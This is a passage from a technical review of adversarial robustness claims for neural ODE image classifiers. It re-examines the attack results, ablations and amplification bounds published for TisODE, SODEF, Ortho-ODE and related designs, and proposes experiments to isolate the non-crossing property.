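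*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, Yan's 2022 thesis, repeats the TisODE derivation and its conclusion unchanged, a year after Kang and colleagues published their objection.

Kang and colleagues' condition is closer to what a robustness argument needs, but it does not guarantee robustness at a given budget either. It ensures that some distance δ exists but not how large it is, and an attacker may be able to change the features by more than δ. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an exact bound on the perturbation is hard to derive and depends on the data and the model, so they test it experimentally. Their constraints also hold only on average, so individual images can violate them. And a perturbation can grow at first even if it converges as time goes to infinity. This can happen in the earlier flow with f(x, y) = (−x + 10y, −y), although both of its eigenvalues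 are −1.

Boundaries also remain whenever a flow has more than one stable equilibrium. The states that converge to each equilibrium form an open region, and separate open regions cannot fill the whole space, so there must be a boundary between them. Two starting points on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close and still end at different equilibria. Contractive dynamics would rule this out, because they shrink all distances. Without contraction, the protection depends on how far the features of actual images are from the boundary, and neither the steady-state loss nor the eigenvalues at an equilibrium measure that distance.

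## Reading the attack results offered as evidence

Neither non-crossing nor a low steady-state loss guarantees robustness, but training might still tend to produce robust neural ODEs. Yan and colleagues offer attack results as evidence that it does. Whether ODENets are harder to fool than comparable CNNs is a separate question from whether non-crossing is the reason.

### The original comparison

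Yan and colleagues used MNIST, ImgNet10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. ImgNet10 has ten classes, each with 3,000 training images and 300 test images. Each ODENet has about as many parameters as the CNN it is compared with, and both use the same training schedule and weight decay. Yan and colleagues trained every network three times from different random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation.

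One group of networks was trained on clean images only. The other was also trained on copies of the images with Gaussian noise added, and in the main experiments only this group was attacked with PGD. The table lists the noise-trained networks' results in percent, with PGD and FGSM at the same attack budget.

| Data and budget | Attack | CNN | ODENet | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.0 ± 0.2 | 13.2 ± 1.0 |
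| MNIST, 0.3 | FGSM | 54.2 ± 1.1 | 71.5 ± 1.1 | 75.7 ± 1.4 |
| SVHN, 5/255 | PGD | 14.0 ± 0.5 | 27.2 ± 1.4 | 28.2 ± 0.3 |
| SVHN, 5/255 | FGSM | 25.3 ± 0.6 | 49.4 ± 1.0 | 51.6 ± 1.2 |
| ImgNet10, 5/255 | PGD | 11.2 ± 1.2 | 12.3 ± 0.6 | 14.5 ± 1.1 |
| ImgNet10, 5/255 | FGSM | 40.9 ± 1.8 | 42.0 ± 0.4 | 44.3 ± 0.7 |

These percentages cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so each network is scored on its own set of images. This hardly matters for MNIST, where clean accuracy was about 99.5%, but it matters more for ImgNet10, where clean accuracy was about 80%. If the noise-trained TisODE also reached 80%, its 14.5% under PGD corresponds to about 12% of all test images.

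On MNIST and SVHN, the ODENet's lead over the CNN is much larger than the variation between seeds. On ImgNet10, its lead under PGD is 1.1 points, about the size of the standard deviations. TisODE's lead over the ODENet under PGD is 0.2 points on MNIST and 1.0 on SVHN, too small to distinguish from chance with three runs. Its 2.2-point lead on ImgNet10 is more suggestive of a real difference.

The ODENet's lead is larger under FGSM than under PGD on both MNIST (17 points against 13) and SVHN (24 against 13). Without noise training, the ODENet reached 43.0% accuracy and the CNN 13.7% under FGSM at 5/255 on SVHN. The lead also depends heavily on the attack budget. Under PGD on MNIST, the noise-trained ODENet reached 64.7% and the CNN 32.9% at a budget of 0.2, but the ODENet fell to 13.0% at 0.3. The 32-point lead at 0.2 may therefore mean only that the ODENet fails at a somewhat larger budget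 than the CNN.

Some of the FGSM figures overstate robustness. At a budget of 0.5 on MNIST, the noise-trained ODENet kept 19.9% accuracy and TisODE 26.5%. As shown earlier, no classifier can stay above about 11% at that budget against the best possible attack, so FGSM missed some perturbations that cause misclassification.

TisODE's highest score without an added defence appears in an appendix. Yan and colleagues trained MNIST networks on FGSM images with a budget of 0.3, then attacked them with PGD at the same budget. Accuracy under attack was 5.3% for the CNN, 12.3% for the ODENet and 78.9% for TisODE. The paper gives no standard deviations for this test.

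The 78.9% needs a further check because the CNN had learned to withstand FGSM, classifying 98.4% of FGSM images correctly, yet had almost no robustness to PGD. TisODE may have become more robust, or it may only have learned to withstand this particular PGD attack. TisODE's accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.5 was 66.5%, so for at least 55% of the images FGSM failed to find an adversarial perturbation that exists within that budget. Yan and colleagues do not give the number of PGD steps, and they did not try a gradient-free attack.

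The TisODE paper also tests the method in combination with two existing defences. One of them randomly resizes and pads each image. With this defence, an ordinary CNN kept 55.5% accuracy under PGD at 0.3 on MNIST, and adding TisODE raised this to 66.0%. The CNN gained far more from random resizing than from replacing its residual block with a TisODE, which gave only 13.2% accuracy. But random resizing also changes the gradient every time the network runs, so the gain may only mean that PGD had more trouble finding a direction for its attack.

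### Tests by the designers of a rival network

Kang and colleagues tested ODENets and TisODE while proposing SODEF as a better alternative. In one MNIST experiment, they used small networks with four convolutional layers and a linear layer, much like those in the original comparison, but trained them without noise. Under FGSM at 0.3, the ODENet's accuracy was 31.4% and TisODE's was 45.9%. Under PGD, which takes more steps, accuracy fell to 0.29% and 0.4% at the same perturbation size, so almost all of the apparent robustness disappeared.

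The main experiments use much larger feature extractors: ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, for MNIST, and published networks with clean accuracies of about 95% and 88% as starting points for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The dynamics f consist of two fully connected layers, and T is 5, or 10 for the AutoAttack test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | No ODE block | ODENet | TisODE | SODEF |
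|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 10.03 | 29.6 | 36.70 | 63.36 |
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.56 | 1.82 | 45.25 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.1 | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.80 | 55.59 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, ε = 0.1 | 2.39 | 3.36 | 6.82 | 22.35 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 0.00 | 1.33 | 4.06 | 79.10 |

PGD took 20 steps of size 0.1. For the CIFAR images, 0.1 was also the whole budget, so an attack with smaller steps might have been more effective. Kang and colleagues also rescale these images before passing them to the network. Their remarks on attack strength suggest that the budget applies to the rescaled values, which would make it about 5/255 on the original scale. If it applies to the original values instead, it is about 25/255. AutoAttack could change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5.

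For every image counted as a failure, the attack found a perturbation that changed the predicted class, so these particular TisODE networks are not robust at these budgets. This holds even if the designers of a rival, who have little reason to make TisODE look good, trained it less carefully than its own designers would.

SODEF's high scores are less reliable, since they might come from attacks that failed. When Kang and colleagues made PGD images for a ResNet18 without an ODE block and tested SODEF on them, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 55.59% to 34%. Images made for a different network should normally reduce accuracy less than images made for SODEF itself. Kang and colleagues suggest that SODEF may mask its gradients, although in another experiment, with a simpler version of SODEF, the direct attack was stronger.

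The results of AutoAttack's individual attacks show how unreliable a ranking from one attack can be. Two of its four attacks are improved versions of PGD that follow the gradients of different losses. The table gives the percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 after each of these two attacks and after all four.

| Attack | No ODE block | ODENet | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved PGD, cross-entropy loss | 23.30 | 6.75 | 14.32 |
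| Improved PGD, loss based on score differences | 7.33 | 22.00 | 24.20 |
| All four attacks together | 0.00 | 1.33 | 4.06 |

The network without an ODE block appears the most robust of the three when the attack uses the usual cross-entropy loss, but the least robust when it uses the other loss. The attacks together fool all three networks on nearly every image. PGD alone can therefore leave a network with 14% or 24% accuracy even though other attacks would bring it close to zero. Most of the PGD scores in the original comparison are in or below this range.

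### Figures that disagree

Kang and colleagues report different results for TisODE in their text and in their tables. For CIFAR-10, the text gives only SODEF's lead over TisODE, but readers can calculate TisODE's score from it.

| Test | ODENet | TisODE in the tables | TisODE in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 1.56 | 1.82 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 3.21 | 3.80 | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 3.36 | 6.82 | 3.44 |
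| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 1.33 | 4.06 | less than 3 |

None of these differences would make TisODE robust, but they do affect its comparison with the ODENet. TisODE does worse than the ODENet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 according to the text, but better according to the tables. So these experiments do not establish that the steady-state loss helps against PGD on those two datasets.

The larger disagreement is between papers. Under PGD at 0.3 on MNIST, the ODENet kept 13.0% accuracy in the original comparison but between 0.29% and 1.56% in the later tests. The extractors, solvers and integration times differ, but noise training is the most likely explanation. Yan and colleagues also attacked an ODENet trained only on clean images, which kept 11.8% at the smaller budget of 0.2, compared with 64.7% for the noise-trained one. The clean-trained network took 20 Euler steps instead of ten. Its accuracy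 could easily be close to zero at 0.3, so the two sets of results are compatible.

One result from Kang and colleagues does favour the ODE block. They ran FGSM on the features that enter the block instead of on the pixels. This bypasses the feature extractor and tests the part of the network to which the theorem applies. At a budget of 0.5, accuracy was 0% for the network without an ODE block, 18.5% for the ODENet and 59.9% for SODEF. But the scale of the features can differ between networks. If one extractor produces values ten times as large as another's, the same budget is a tenth of the relative change. FGSM is also the weakest of the attacks they used.

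### Adaptive solvers and a recent comparison

Huang and colleagues found that an ODENet on CIFAR-10 had 42.69% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack when it used an adaptive solver, but 0% when it used fixed steps. They attribute the difference to masked gradients. Yan and colleagues used fixed Euler steps, so masking caused by an adaptive solver cannot explain the results in their tables.

*Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (Luo, Zou and Huang, 2025) describes the contribution of a 2019 study by Carrara and colleagues as tuning the solver's error tolerance. A looser tolerance can itself make PGD less effective. In tests by Huang and colleagues, loosening it from 0.001 to 0.1 raised the ODENet's accuracy from 36.19% to 42.69%. Any gain from changing the tolerance therefore needs to be confirmed with an attack that does not use gradients.

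On four datasets, Luo and colleagues also compare a ResNet-18 with a plain neural ODE that uses a ResNet-18 as its extractor. Their main comparison covers several neural ODEs designed for stability, including SODEF but not TisODE. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over five attacks, each at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | Neural ODE |
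|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 65.61 | 66.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.26 | 40.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.37 | 17.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10.38 | 10.41 |

The two networks differ by about half a point or less. The paper nevertheless opens by crediting neural ODEs with "intrinsic robustness".

The averages are too high to show how robust either network is. On CIFAR-10, PGD at 16/255 left the ResNet-18 at 51.97% accuracy, while FGSM at the same budget left it at 30.99%. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, so something limited its search. PGD took only ten steps, each an eighth of the budget. Jitter, another iterated attack and the most effective in the comparison, reduced the ResNet-18 to 6.90% and the neural ODE to 7.02%, which is not a meaningful advantage for the neural ODE.

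These results and those of Kang and colleagues don't rule out a benefit from the ODE block itself. With a large extractor, an attacker can do most of the damage before the features reach the block, which would hide a difference between blocks. In the small networks of the original comparison, the block makes up half the convolutional layers for MNIST and SVHN, so its effect is easier to see.

The ODENet's advantage on MNIST and SVHN is therefore probably real for those small networks and attacks. It is absent or tiny in the larger networks, and it almost disappears under AutoAttack.

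### Other differences between the ODENet and the CNN

Even where the ODENet clearly outperforms the CNN, the two differ in more than whether their trajectories can cross. Most importantly, the CNN applies f once, while the ODENet applies it ten times.

Yan and colleagues tested this in an appendix by giving both networks 20 evaluations of f with shared weights. The table compares the results with those of the main experiment. All networks were trained on clean MNIST images, and the figures are percentages.

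| Attack | CNN, 1 block | CNN, 20 shared blocks | ODENet, 10 steps | ODENet, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 24.0 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 53.4 |

Giving the ODENet and the CNN the same number of evaluations reduces the gap between them from 20.1 points to 5.6 at a budget of 0.15, and from 18.1 to 3.7 at 0.3. Repeating one residual block 20 times even makes the CNN more robust to FGSM at 0.3 than the ten-step ODENet. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from repeating the block, which adds no parameters and requires no differential equation.

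The ODENet also did better under PGD at 0.2, with 11.8% against 4.8%. Yan and colleagues give no standard deviations for the 20-evaluation networks. In the main experiment, the CNN's score under FGSM at 0.3 had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, so the remaining gaps may be partly due to chance. If they are real, the ODENet's step size of 0.05 could also explain them, since it gives a much smaller bound on stretching for the same L.

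Noise training is another influence. The next table shows what it did to accuracy under FGSM, in percent.

| Data and budget | CNN, clean training | ODENet, clean training | CNN, noise training | ODENet, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 24.0 | 42.1 | 54.2 | 71.5 |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 13.7 | 43.0 | 25.3 | 49.4 |
| ImgNet10, 5/255 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 40.9 | 42.0 |

On MNIST and ImgNet10, the CNN gained more from noise training than from replacing its residual block with a neural ODE. Noise training also reduced the ODENet's lead on ImgNet10 from 7.7 points to 1.1, whereas a property that follows from the differential equation should not disappear when the training images change. Most of the lead remained on MNIST and SVHN, though.

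Every network in the main comparison was trained with weight decay, with the same coefficient for CNNs and ODENets. The same coefficient can still affect the two differently, because the ODENet uses the weights of f ten times for each image and the CNN uses them once, so reducing those weights can change their outputs by different amounts. Yan and colleagues used weight decay partly because it can improve robustness. They report no runs without it, so it is unknown whether an ODENet would still be more robust than a CNN if neither had weight decay.

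It is also uncertain whether the tested ODENets have the non-crossing property at all, since they take finite steps.

Non-crossing holds for the exact trajectories of all neural ODEs, so it cannot explain why one scores higher than another under attack. On MNIST under PGD, SODEF scored 45.25% and the ODENet 1.56%, though masked gradients may account for part of SODEF's score. TisODE also outperformed the ODENet. Whatever causes these differences could also cause the difference between an ODENet and a CNN.

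### The missing ablation for TisODE

Yan and colleagues always remove t and add the steady-state loss together. Without an ablation, which would test each change separately, readers cannot tell whether time-invariance, the steady-state loss or the combination produced the gains.

The small-network experiment by Kang and colleagues comes closest to an ablation. They write that they consider only time-invariant dynamics. If this includes their ODENet baseline, the baseline differs from TisODE only in the steady-state loss. In that case, the loss helped much only against FGSM, a one-step attack, on MNIST, where it raised accuracy from 31.4% to 45.9%. Under PGD on MNIST, accuracy rose only from 0.29% to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 12.9% to 13.1% under FGSM and fell from 7.8% to 7.4% under PGD.

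Changing the final layer had a larger effect in the same experiment. Kang and colleagues replaced the trainable linear classifier with a fixed one whose weight vectors for different classes point as far apart as possible. TisODE's accuracy under PGD then rose from 0.4% to 20.20% on MNIST and from 7.4% to 16.2% on CIFAR-10, although its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.4% to 81.8%. The ODENet's accuracy under PGD on MNIST barely changed (0.29% to 0.30%), so the steady-state loss may matter more when combined with this classifier.

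A full ablation needs four networks, because time-dependent and time-invariant dynamics must each be trained with and without the steady-state loss. The loss can be added to time-dependent dynamics too, because f can receive values of t between T and 2T during training. All four networks should have the same final layer.

### An experiment that would isolate non-crossing

A test of whether non-crossing causes robustness would compare two networks that differ only in whether trajectories can meet. An ODENet and an ordinary CNN differ in other ways too. A residual network that satisfies hL < 1 also differs from an unconstrained one in another way, because the constraint limits how far each step can stretch distances.

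A fairer pair could start from a network with 20 steps of the form z + 0.05 · f(z):

1. Remove the group normalisation from f, since it can make L very large, and rescale the weights during training so that L stays at or below 4. Then hL is at most 0.2. Every step is one-to-one, and the 20 steps together stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.2^20 ≈ 38.
2. Make a second network that is identical except for a fold after the tenth step. In half of the channels, the fold replaces each value v with c + |v − c|, where c is a fixed number in the middle of that channel's usual range. With c = 1, the values 0.7 and 1.3 both become 1.3.
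3. Give both networks the same frozen extractor, and train the rest on clean images with the same weight decay and at least ten random seeds.

The fold sends different states to the same state, so the second network violates the non-crossing property. But the fold adds no trainable parameters, and it never increases the distance between two states, so the upper bound of 38 applies to both networks. If non-crossing makes networks robust, the network without the fold should withstand attacks clearly better at the same clean accuracy. If both do equally well, or the folded network does better, non-crossing does not protect them. Training could still give the two networks different actual amplification factors under the same bound, so one would have to measure those as well.

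The attacks should include AutoAttack and a longer gradient-free search, and should be run on images that both networks classify correctly. The perturbation budget should increase until accuracy is close to zero. If accuracy on MNIST stays well above 11% at a budget of 0.5, the attack is failing and the comparison is invalid.

A companion experiment would keep trajectories from crossing while varying how much the network may stretch distances. With the same 20 steps, limits on L of 1, 4 and 18 all satisfy hL < 1, but they bound the amplification factor at about 2.7, 38 and 376,000. If robustness falls as the limit rises, stretching affects robustness even when no trajectories cross.

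In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) compared ordinary neural ODEs with neural ODEs trained using a penalty that pushes them towards contractive dynamics. They tested both on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and report that the penalty improved average test accuracy by up to 30% under adversarial attacks and up to 34% under noise. Exact trajectories do not cross with or without the penalty, so non-crossing cannot explain the improvement. The general form of the penalty acts only on states that the network visits in training, so it encourages contraction near those states but does not guarantee it elsewhere.

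## Measuring how much a trained neural ODE amplifies perturbations

Exact trajectories do not cross in any neural ODE, robust or fragile, so judging a particular network takes numbers from that network. Three calculations supply them:

1. At each test input, calculate how much the trained block stretches a tiny perturbation.
2. Bound the stretching over all states, which turns a measurement into a guarantee.
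3. Combine this bound with the extractor's Lipschitz constant and the score gap. The result is a certified radius, a length below which no perturbation of the image can change the predicted class.

### Local amplification at one input

On a tiny perturbation, the flow map acts like a matrix, its Jacobian DΦ. Let ‖DΦ‖ be the largest factor by which this matrix stretches any vector. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent of an input is then

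λ = (1/T) · ln ‖DΦ‖

Kuehn and Wöhrer define the exponent λ so that a tiny perturbation in the worst direction grows by a factor of e^(λT) over the integration time T. Their second formula, based on the largest eigenvalue of DΦᵀDΦ, needs an extra factor of 1/2 because that eigenvalue is the square of the stretching factor. Networks with different integration times should be compared by e^(λT), since an exponent of 2 with T = 1 and an exponent of 0.2 with T = 10 both give a factor of about 7.4.

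With 9,216 features, DΦ has about 85 million entries, but one can find its largest stretching factor without writing it out. For a network that takes Euler steps of size h:

1. Choose a random direction v of length 1.
2. Run the network from the input. At each step, replace v with v + hJv, where J is the Jacobian of f at the current state. The final length of v is the growth of a tiny perturbation in the chosen direction.
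3. Send the final v back through the steps in reverse order, using the transpose of J each time. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the next starting direction.
4. Repeat until the length found in step 2 settles. It settles at ‖DΦ‖.

Automatic differentiation can compute both passes. The calculation follows the actual Euler steps, so its result applies to the network that classifies the images rather than to an idealised flow.

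The exponent can mislead because it describes only an extremely small neighbourhood of the input. In the earlier flow dz/dt = 10(z − z³) with T = 1, trajectories from −0.01 and 0.01 end near −1 and 1. The local factor at 0.01 is 0.002, which gives a strongly negative exponent of about −6.2, even though shifting the input from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the output by about 2, a hundred times as far. The exponent is positive only within about 0.0013 of the boundary at 0, and a survey of test inputs could easily miss such a narrow strip.

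Calculating exponents at points between inputs therefore also helps, for example along the straight line from a test image's features to those of its closest known adversarial example. The amplification factor for two inputs is at most the average of the local factors on the line between them. In the flow above, the local factor ranges from 0.002 at both ends of the line to 22,026 in the middle, and averages 100.

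### From a bound to a certified radius

A guarantee has to cover every input an attacker could reach. As shown earlier, the amplification factor is at most e^(μT), where μ is the upper limit of the Jacobian's logarithmic norm over all states. For a single-layer block, f(z) = σ(Az + b), one can estimate μ from the weights alone. The Jacobian is DA, where D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of the activation function σ at the current state. De Marinis and colleagues use an activation whose slope always lies between 0.1 and 1, and search for the slopes that maximize the logarithmic norm of DA.

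The largest value occurs when every slope is either 0.1 or 1. With 64 features, that leaves 2^64 combinations, too many to check. De Marinis and colleagues use a local search, which can stop at a combination that gives a larger value than its neighbours but not the largest overall. Their three-dimensional example has two such combinations. If the search misses the largest value, the computed μ is too low and the certificate is invalid. A safe replacement is ‖A‖, the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The logarithmic norm of DA cannot exceed ‖A‖, because no slope is above 1, but ‖A‖ usually gives a weaker guarantee.

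For a worked example, take the value of about 4.65 that De Marinis and colleagues report in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* for a network trained on MNIST with T = 1, and suppose that the search did find the maximum. The amplification factor is then at most 104.6. The final layer has norm 1, so the weight vectors of two classes differ by at most √2 ≈ 1.41. The paper gives no value for the extractor's constant K or for the score gaps, so let K be 2 and let the correct class lead every other class by 3. By the inequality from the first section, the certified radius is

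3 / (104.6 · 2 · 1.41) ≈ 0.010.

This is a Euclidean length. Changing all 784 pixels by ε produces a perturbation of length 28ε, so the certificate covers changes of up to 0.00036 per pixel, less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. The table shows how the result depends on μ and on the score gap.

| μ | Amplification at most | Score gap | Certified radius | Brightness levels per pixel |
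|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.65 | 104.6 | 3 | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 3 | 0.39 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 3.2 |

Lowering μ from 4.65 to 1 makes the certified radius 38 times as large if the score gap stays at 3. If lowering μ also shrinks the gap to 1, the radius becomes only about 13 times as large.

The certificate may be very pessimistic. FGSM needed a perturbation of about 0.06, or 15 brightness levels, to reduce the same MNIST network's accuracy to 49.5%. If K = 2 and a score gap of 3 are realistic, the true robustness of a typical image could be anywhere between a tenth of a level and 15 levels.

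One way to narrow this range is to bound the logarithmic norm only over states that a perturbed trajectory can reach. For a trial radius r, a perturbed trajectory is at most K · r · e^(μt) from the original at time t, provided that μ bounds the logarithmic norm throughout the tube of states within that distance of the original. If the certified radius recalculated with such a μ is at least r, then r is certified.

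For a network with large Euler steps, a product has to replace the exponential e^(μT). Each step stretches distances by at most the largest value of ‖I + hJ‖ over the states in question, so the product of these values over all steps bounds how much the discretized network amplifies a perturbation.

### Measured exponents and logarithmic norms

Kuehn and Wöhrer calculated exponents for two neural ODEs that separate two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, a standard toy problem called "moons". They trained on 4,000 points, with 100 Euler steps and T = 10. The block acts directly on the points, without a feature extractor, and a final linear layer predicts the class. One network is time-invariant, and the other switches between five sets of weights.

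In both networks, the largest exponents form a narrow ridge that roughly follows the decision boundary, the curve where the predicted class changes. The match is inexact because the exponent does not include the final layer. At the ridge, nearby points separate in every direction in the time-invariant network, but in the network with five sets of weights they separate in one direction and draw together in the other.

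We should expect some stretching between classes. Suppose a dog image and a car image have features only 0.5 apart, and the network scores the correct class 2 higher than the other class for each image. The difference between the two scores must change by 4 from one image to the other. If the weight vectors of the two classes differ by 1.41, the end states must be at least 2.83 apart, so the block has to amplify the distance by a factor of at least 5.7. The local amplification factor must then be at least 5.7 somewhere on the line between the two feature vectors. A ridge forms when the flow concentrates this stretching near the boundary.

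The final layer can do the stretching instead. If its weights are 5.7 times as large, the end states only need to be 0.5 apart, and the block doesn't have to amplify anything. This is roughly what happened when Kuehn and Wöhrer trained a network with a penalty on large exponents over the whole interval from 0 to 10. In the time-invariant network, the exponents fell almost equally everywhere and the trajectories became shorter, but the map of predictions hardly changed because the final layer compensated. They conclude that one should always judge a reduced exponent together with the final layer.

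They had more success penalising the early part of the flow. In the unpenalised networks, the early dynamics straighten the curved boundary between the crescents, and the later dynamics push the two classes further apart. For the time-invariant network, they penalised exponents above 0.05 between times 0 and 2, which means stretching by more than about 11% in that period. The ridge around the origin disappeared from the exponents for the full interval, and the strip of points where the network's classification is undecided became wider. Shortening the penalised period also saves computation, since the computation needed for the penalty's gradient grows with the square of the period's length.

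Kuehn and Wöhrer write that this improves adversarial robustness, but they support the claim with plots and don't report accuracy under attack. A wider undecided strip reduces the network's confidence near the boundary and may make attacks easier to detect. But an attack succeeds once the perturbed point crosses the boundary, and if the boundary stays in place, every training point is as far from it as before. All their experiments are in two dimensions, and they leave images to future work.

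For images, the main published measurement is the logarithmic norm used in the worked example. De Marinis and colleagues write that neural ODEs trained for classification without constraints have a positive μ and are therefore "intrinsically expansive". A positive μ means that at some state, some small difference between trajectories is growing at that moment. But the trajectories of real images may never pass through such a state, or the difference may shrink again before time T. Finite-time exponents at the test images would show whether small differences grow overall by time T, and computing them takes only a few extra passes through the network.

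The paper illustrates the danger with the FGSM attack, which lowers accuracy from 97.67% on clean images to 74.70% at a budget of 0.04 and 14.26% at 0.10. The paper on minimal weight changes gives identical figures for its unmodified network, so the two papers report the same experiment and are not independent evidence.

A network can also stretch perturbations outside the block even when the block's exponent is low, and a high exponent can be irrelevant to the task. Kuehn and Wöhrer describe earlier work by Storm and colleagues on ordinary feedforward networks, where exponents became positive everywhere once the networks were wide enough. The final layer could then separate the classes with almost any earlier weights, even ones frozen before training.

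### Negative eigenvalues and eventual convergence

Papers on stable neural ODEs often report the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of f. Negative real parts do not rule out growth by time T, as shown earlier for the Jacobian

(−1, 10)
(0, −1)

whose eigenvalues are both −1. The table follows the worst perturbation over time.

| T | Amplification factor | Finite-time exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 1.31 |
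| 2 | 2.7 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | −0.54 |

Growth peaks around T = 1, and the perturbation does not fall below its original size until about T = 3.6. The exponent approaches the eigenvalue of −1 only as T becomes very large. Changing the 10 to 1,000 leaves the eigenvalues at −1 but raises the growth factor at T = 1 to about 368.

The eigenvalue plots that Kang and colleagues offer as evidence for SODEF therefore need a further check, because a network with the Jacobian above would pass an eigenvalue test. SODEF usually runs to T = 5. By then the perturbation in the example has shrunk below its original size, but with 100 in place of 10 in the Jacobian, it would still be 3.4 times its original size.

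The constraints used to train SODEF are more useful than the eigenvalues. They push each diagonal entry of the Jacobian to be negative and larger in magnitude than the other entries in its row combined. If every row meets this condition, the largest difference in any single feature between two nearby trajectories cannot grow, because the diagonal entry for that feature shrinks the difference faster than the other features can increase it. The example matrix violates the condition, since its off-diagonal entry of 10 is larger than the diagonal entry's magnitude of 1.

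This protection is incomplete in practice. The training loss sums the dominance condition over all rows, so a row that satisfies it easily can offset one that violates it. The loss also applies only at the start of each trajectory. Even if the largest difference in any feature doesn't grow, a perturbation can spread from one feature to many, and with 64 features this could increase its Euclidean length up to eightfold.

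A better plot would use the same Jacobians to show the largest row sum, where each row's sum is its diagonal entry plus the absolute values of its other entries. If this value stays negative at all states in a tube around a trajectory, the largest single-feature difference cannot grow for perturbations that remain inside the tube. The logarithmic norm provides the same kind of test for Euclidean lengths, and it correctly indicates growth in the example.

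Trajectories that all eventually converge to the same point can still be far apart at time T. Zakwan and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier design based on asymptotic stability, noting that the distance between trajectories can become arbitrarily large at a finite time before they converge.

The flow dz/dt = 10z(1 − z) shows this with a single feature. Every trajectory that starts above 0 converges to 1. Two trajectories that start at 0.0001 and 0.00001 are initially 0.00009 apart. At time 1 they have reached about 0.69 and 0.18, so the distance between them has grown by a factor of about 5,600. A classifier that reads the state at time 1 and separates the classes at 0.5 therefore puts the two inputs in different classes, even though both trajectories are within 0.0003 of 1 by time 2.

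Contractive dynamics avoid both problems at any T, because distances shrink from the start.

### Orthogonal layers

*Ortho-ODE* limits the Lipschitz constant L of the dynamics by building f from orthogonal convolutions, which preserve the length of every vector. It uses the Cayley transform,

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

where A is a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The result Q is always orthogonal, so training can adjust A freely without breaking the constraint. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, then L is at most 1. With T = 1, the amplification factor must lie between 0.37 and 2.72. The constraint thus rules out strong expansion, but it also rules out strong contraction, which would help against attacks.

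The method does not control the layers before the block. The paper assumes that the features of a perturbed image are close to those of the original, which leaves out one of the three factors in the certified radius. The table gives some of the paper's results in percent.

| Data | Network | No attack | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 0.2 | PGD, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain neural ODE | 97.84 | 34.78 | 64.89 | 13.02 |
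| MNIST | Ortho-ODE | 99.14 | 37.52 | 67.86 | 11.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain neural ODE | 82.70 | 38.12 | 49.18 | 12.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ortho-ODE | 85.69 | 36.89 | 50.78 | 11.40 |

Ortho-ODE's gains are small, and it does worse than the plain neural ODE in three of the six comparisons under attack, although the abstract says that controlling L can significantly improve robustness. The accuracies under attack are also hard to believe, because PGD at 0.2 allows perturbations more than six times as large as FGSM at 8/255 and takes more steps, yet leaves both networks with much higher accuracy. Either the two perturbation sizes are on different scales or PGD was failing. Ortho-ODE does not reduce clean accuracy compared with the plain neural ODE, but on CIFAR-10 a residual network with about as many parameters reached 91.12%.

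### Minimal weight changes

De Marinis and colleagues lower μ directly. They first train a network in the usual way, then choose a lower target for μ and look for the smallest change to the weight matrix A that reaches it. An inner loop holds the size of the change fixed and finds the direction that lowers the logarithmic norm most, and an outer loop adjusts the size until the logarithmic norm equals the target. They then freeze the corrected matrix and retrain the other layers. They keep the norms of the layers before the block at their earlier values and the norm of the final layer at 1, so these layers cannot grow to restore the lost amplification.

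They compared the corrected network with the original and with a non-expansive design, dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), whose μ cannot be positive. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on clean images and then under FGSM.

| Data and budget | Original | Corrected | Non-expansive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.10 | 97.67 / 14.26 | 97.72 / 61.93 | 90.20 / 55.62 |
| FashionMNIST, 0.05 | 88.24 / 18.01 | 88.44 / 50.49 | 83.32 / 47.97 |
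| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 74.62 / 37.54 | 76.23 / 51.54 | 75.15 / 46.04 |
| SVHN, 0.010 | 91.73 / 35.98 | 92.18 / 59.70 | 90.71 / 55.32 |

The table cannot establish that the corrected network gains robustness without losing clean accuracy. De Marinis and colleagues chose the target for μ that did best in validation at each attack budget, so the clean accuracy of 97.72% and the 61.93% under attack may belong to two different networks. Their validation results confirm that lower targets reduce clean accuracy, so a single network tuned for the larger budget would probably score below 97.72% on clean images.

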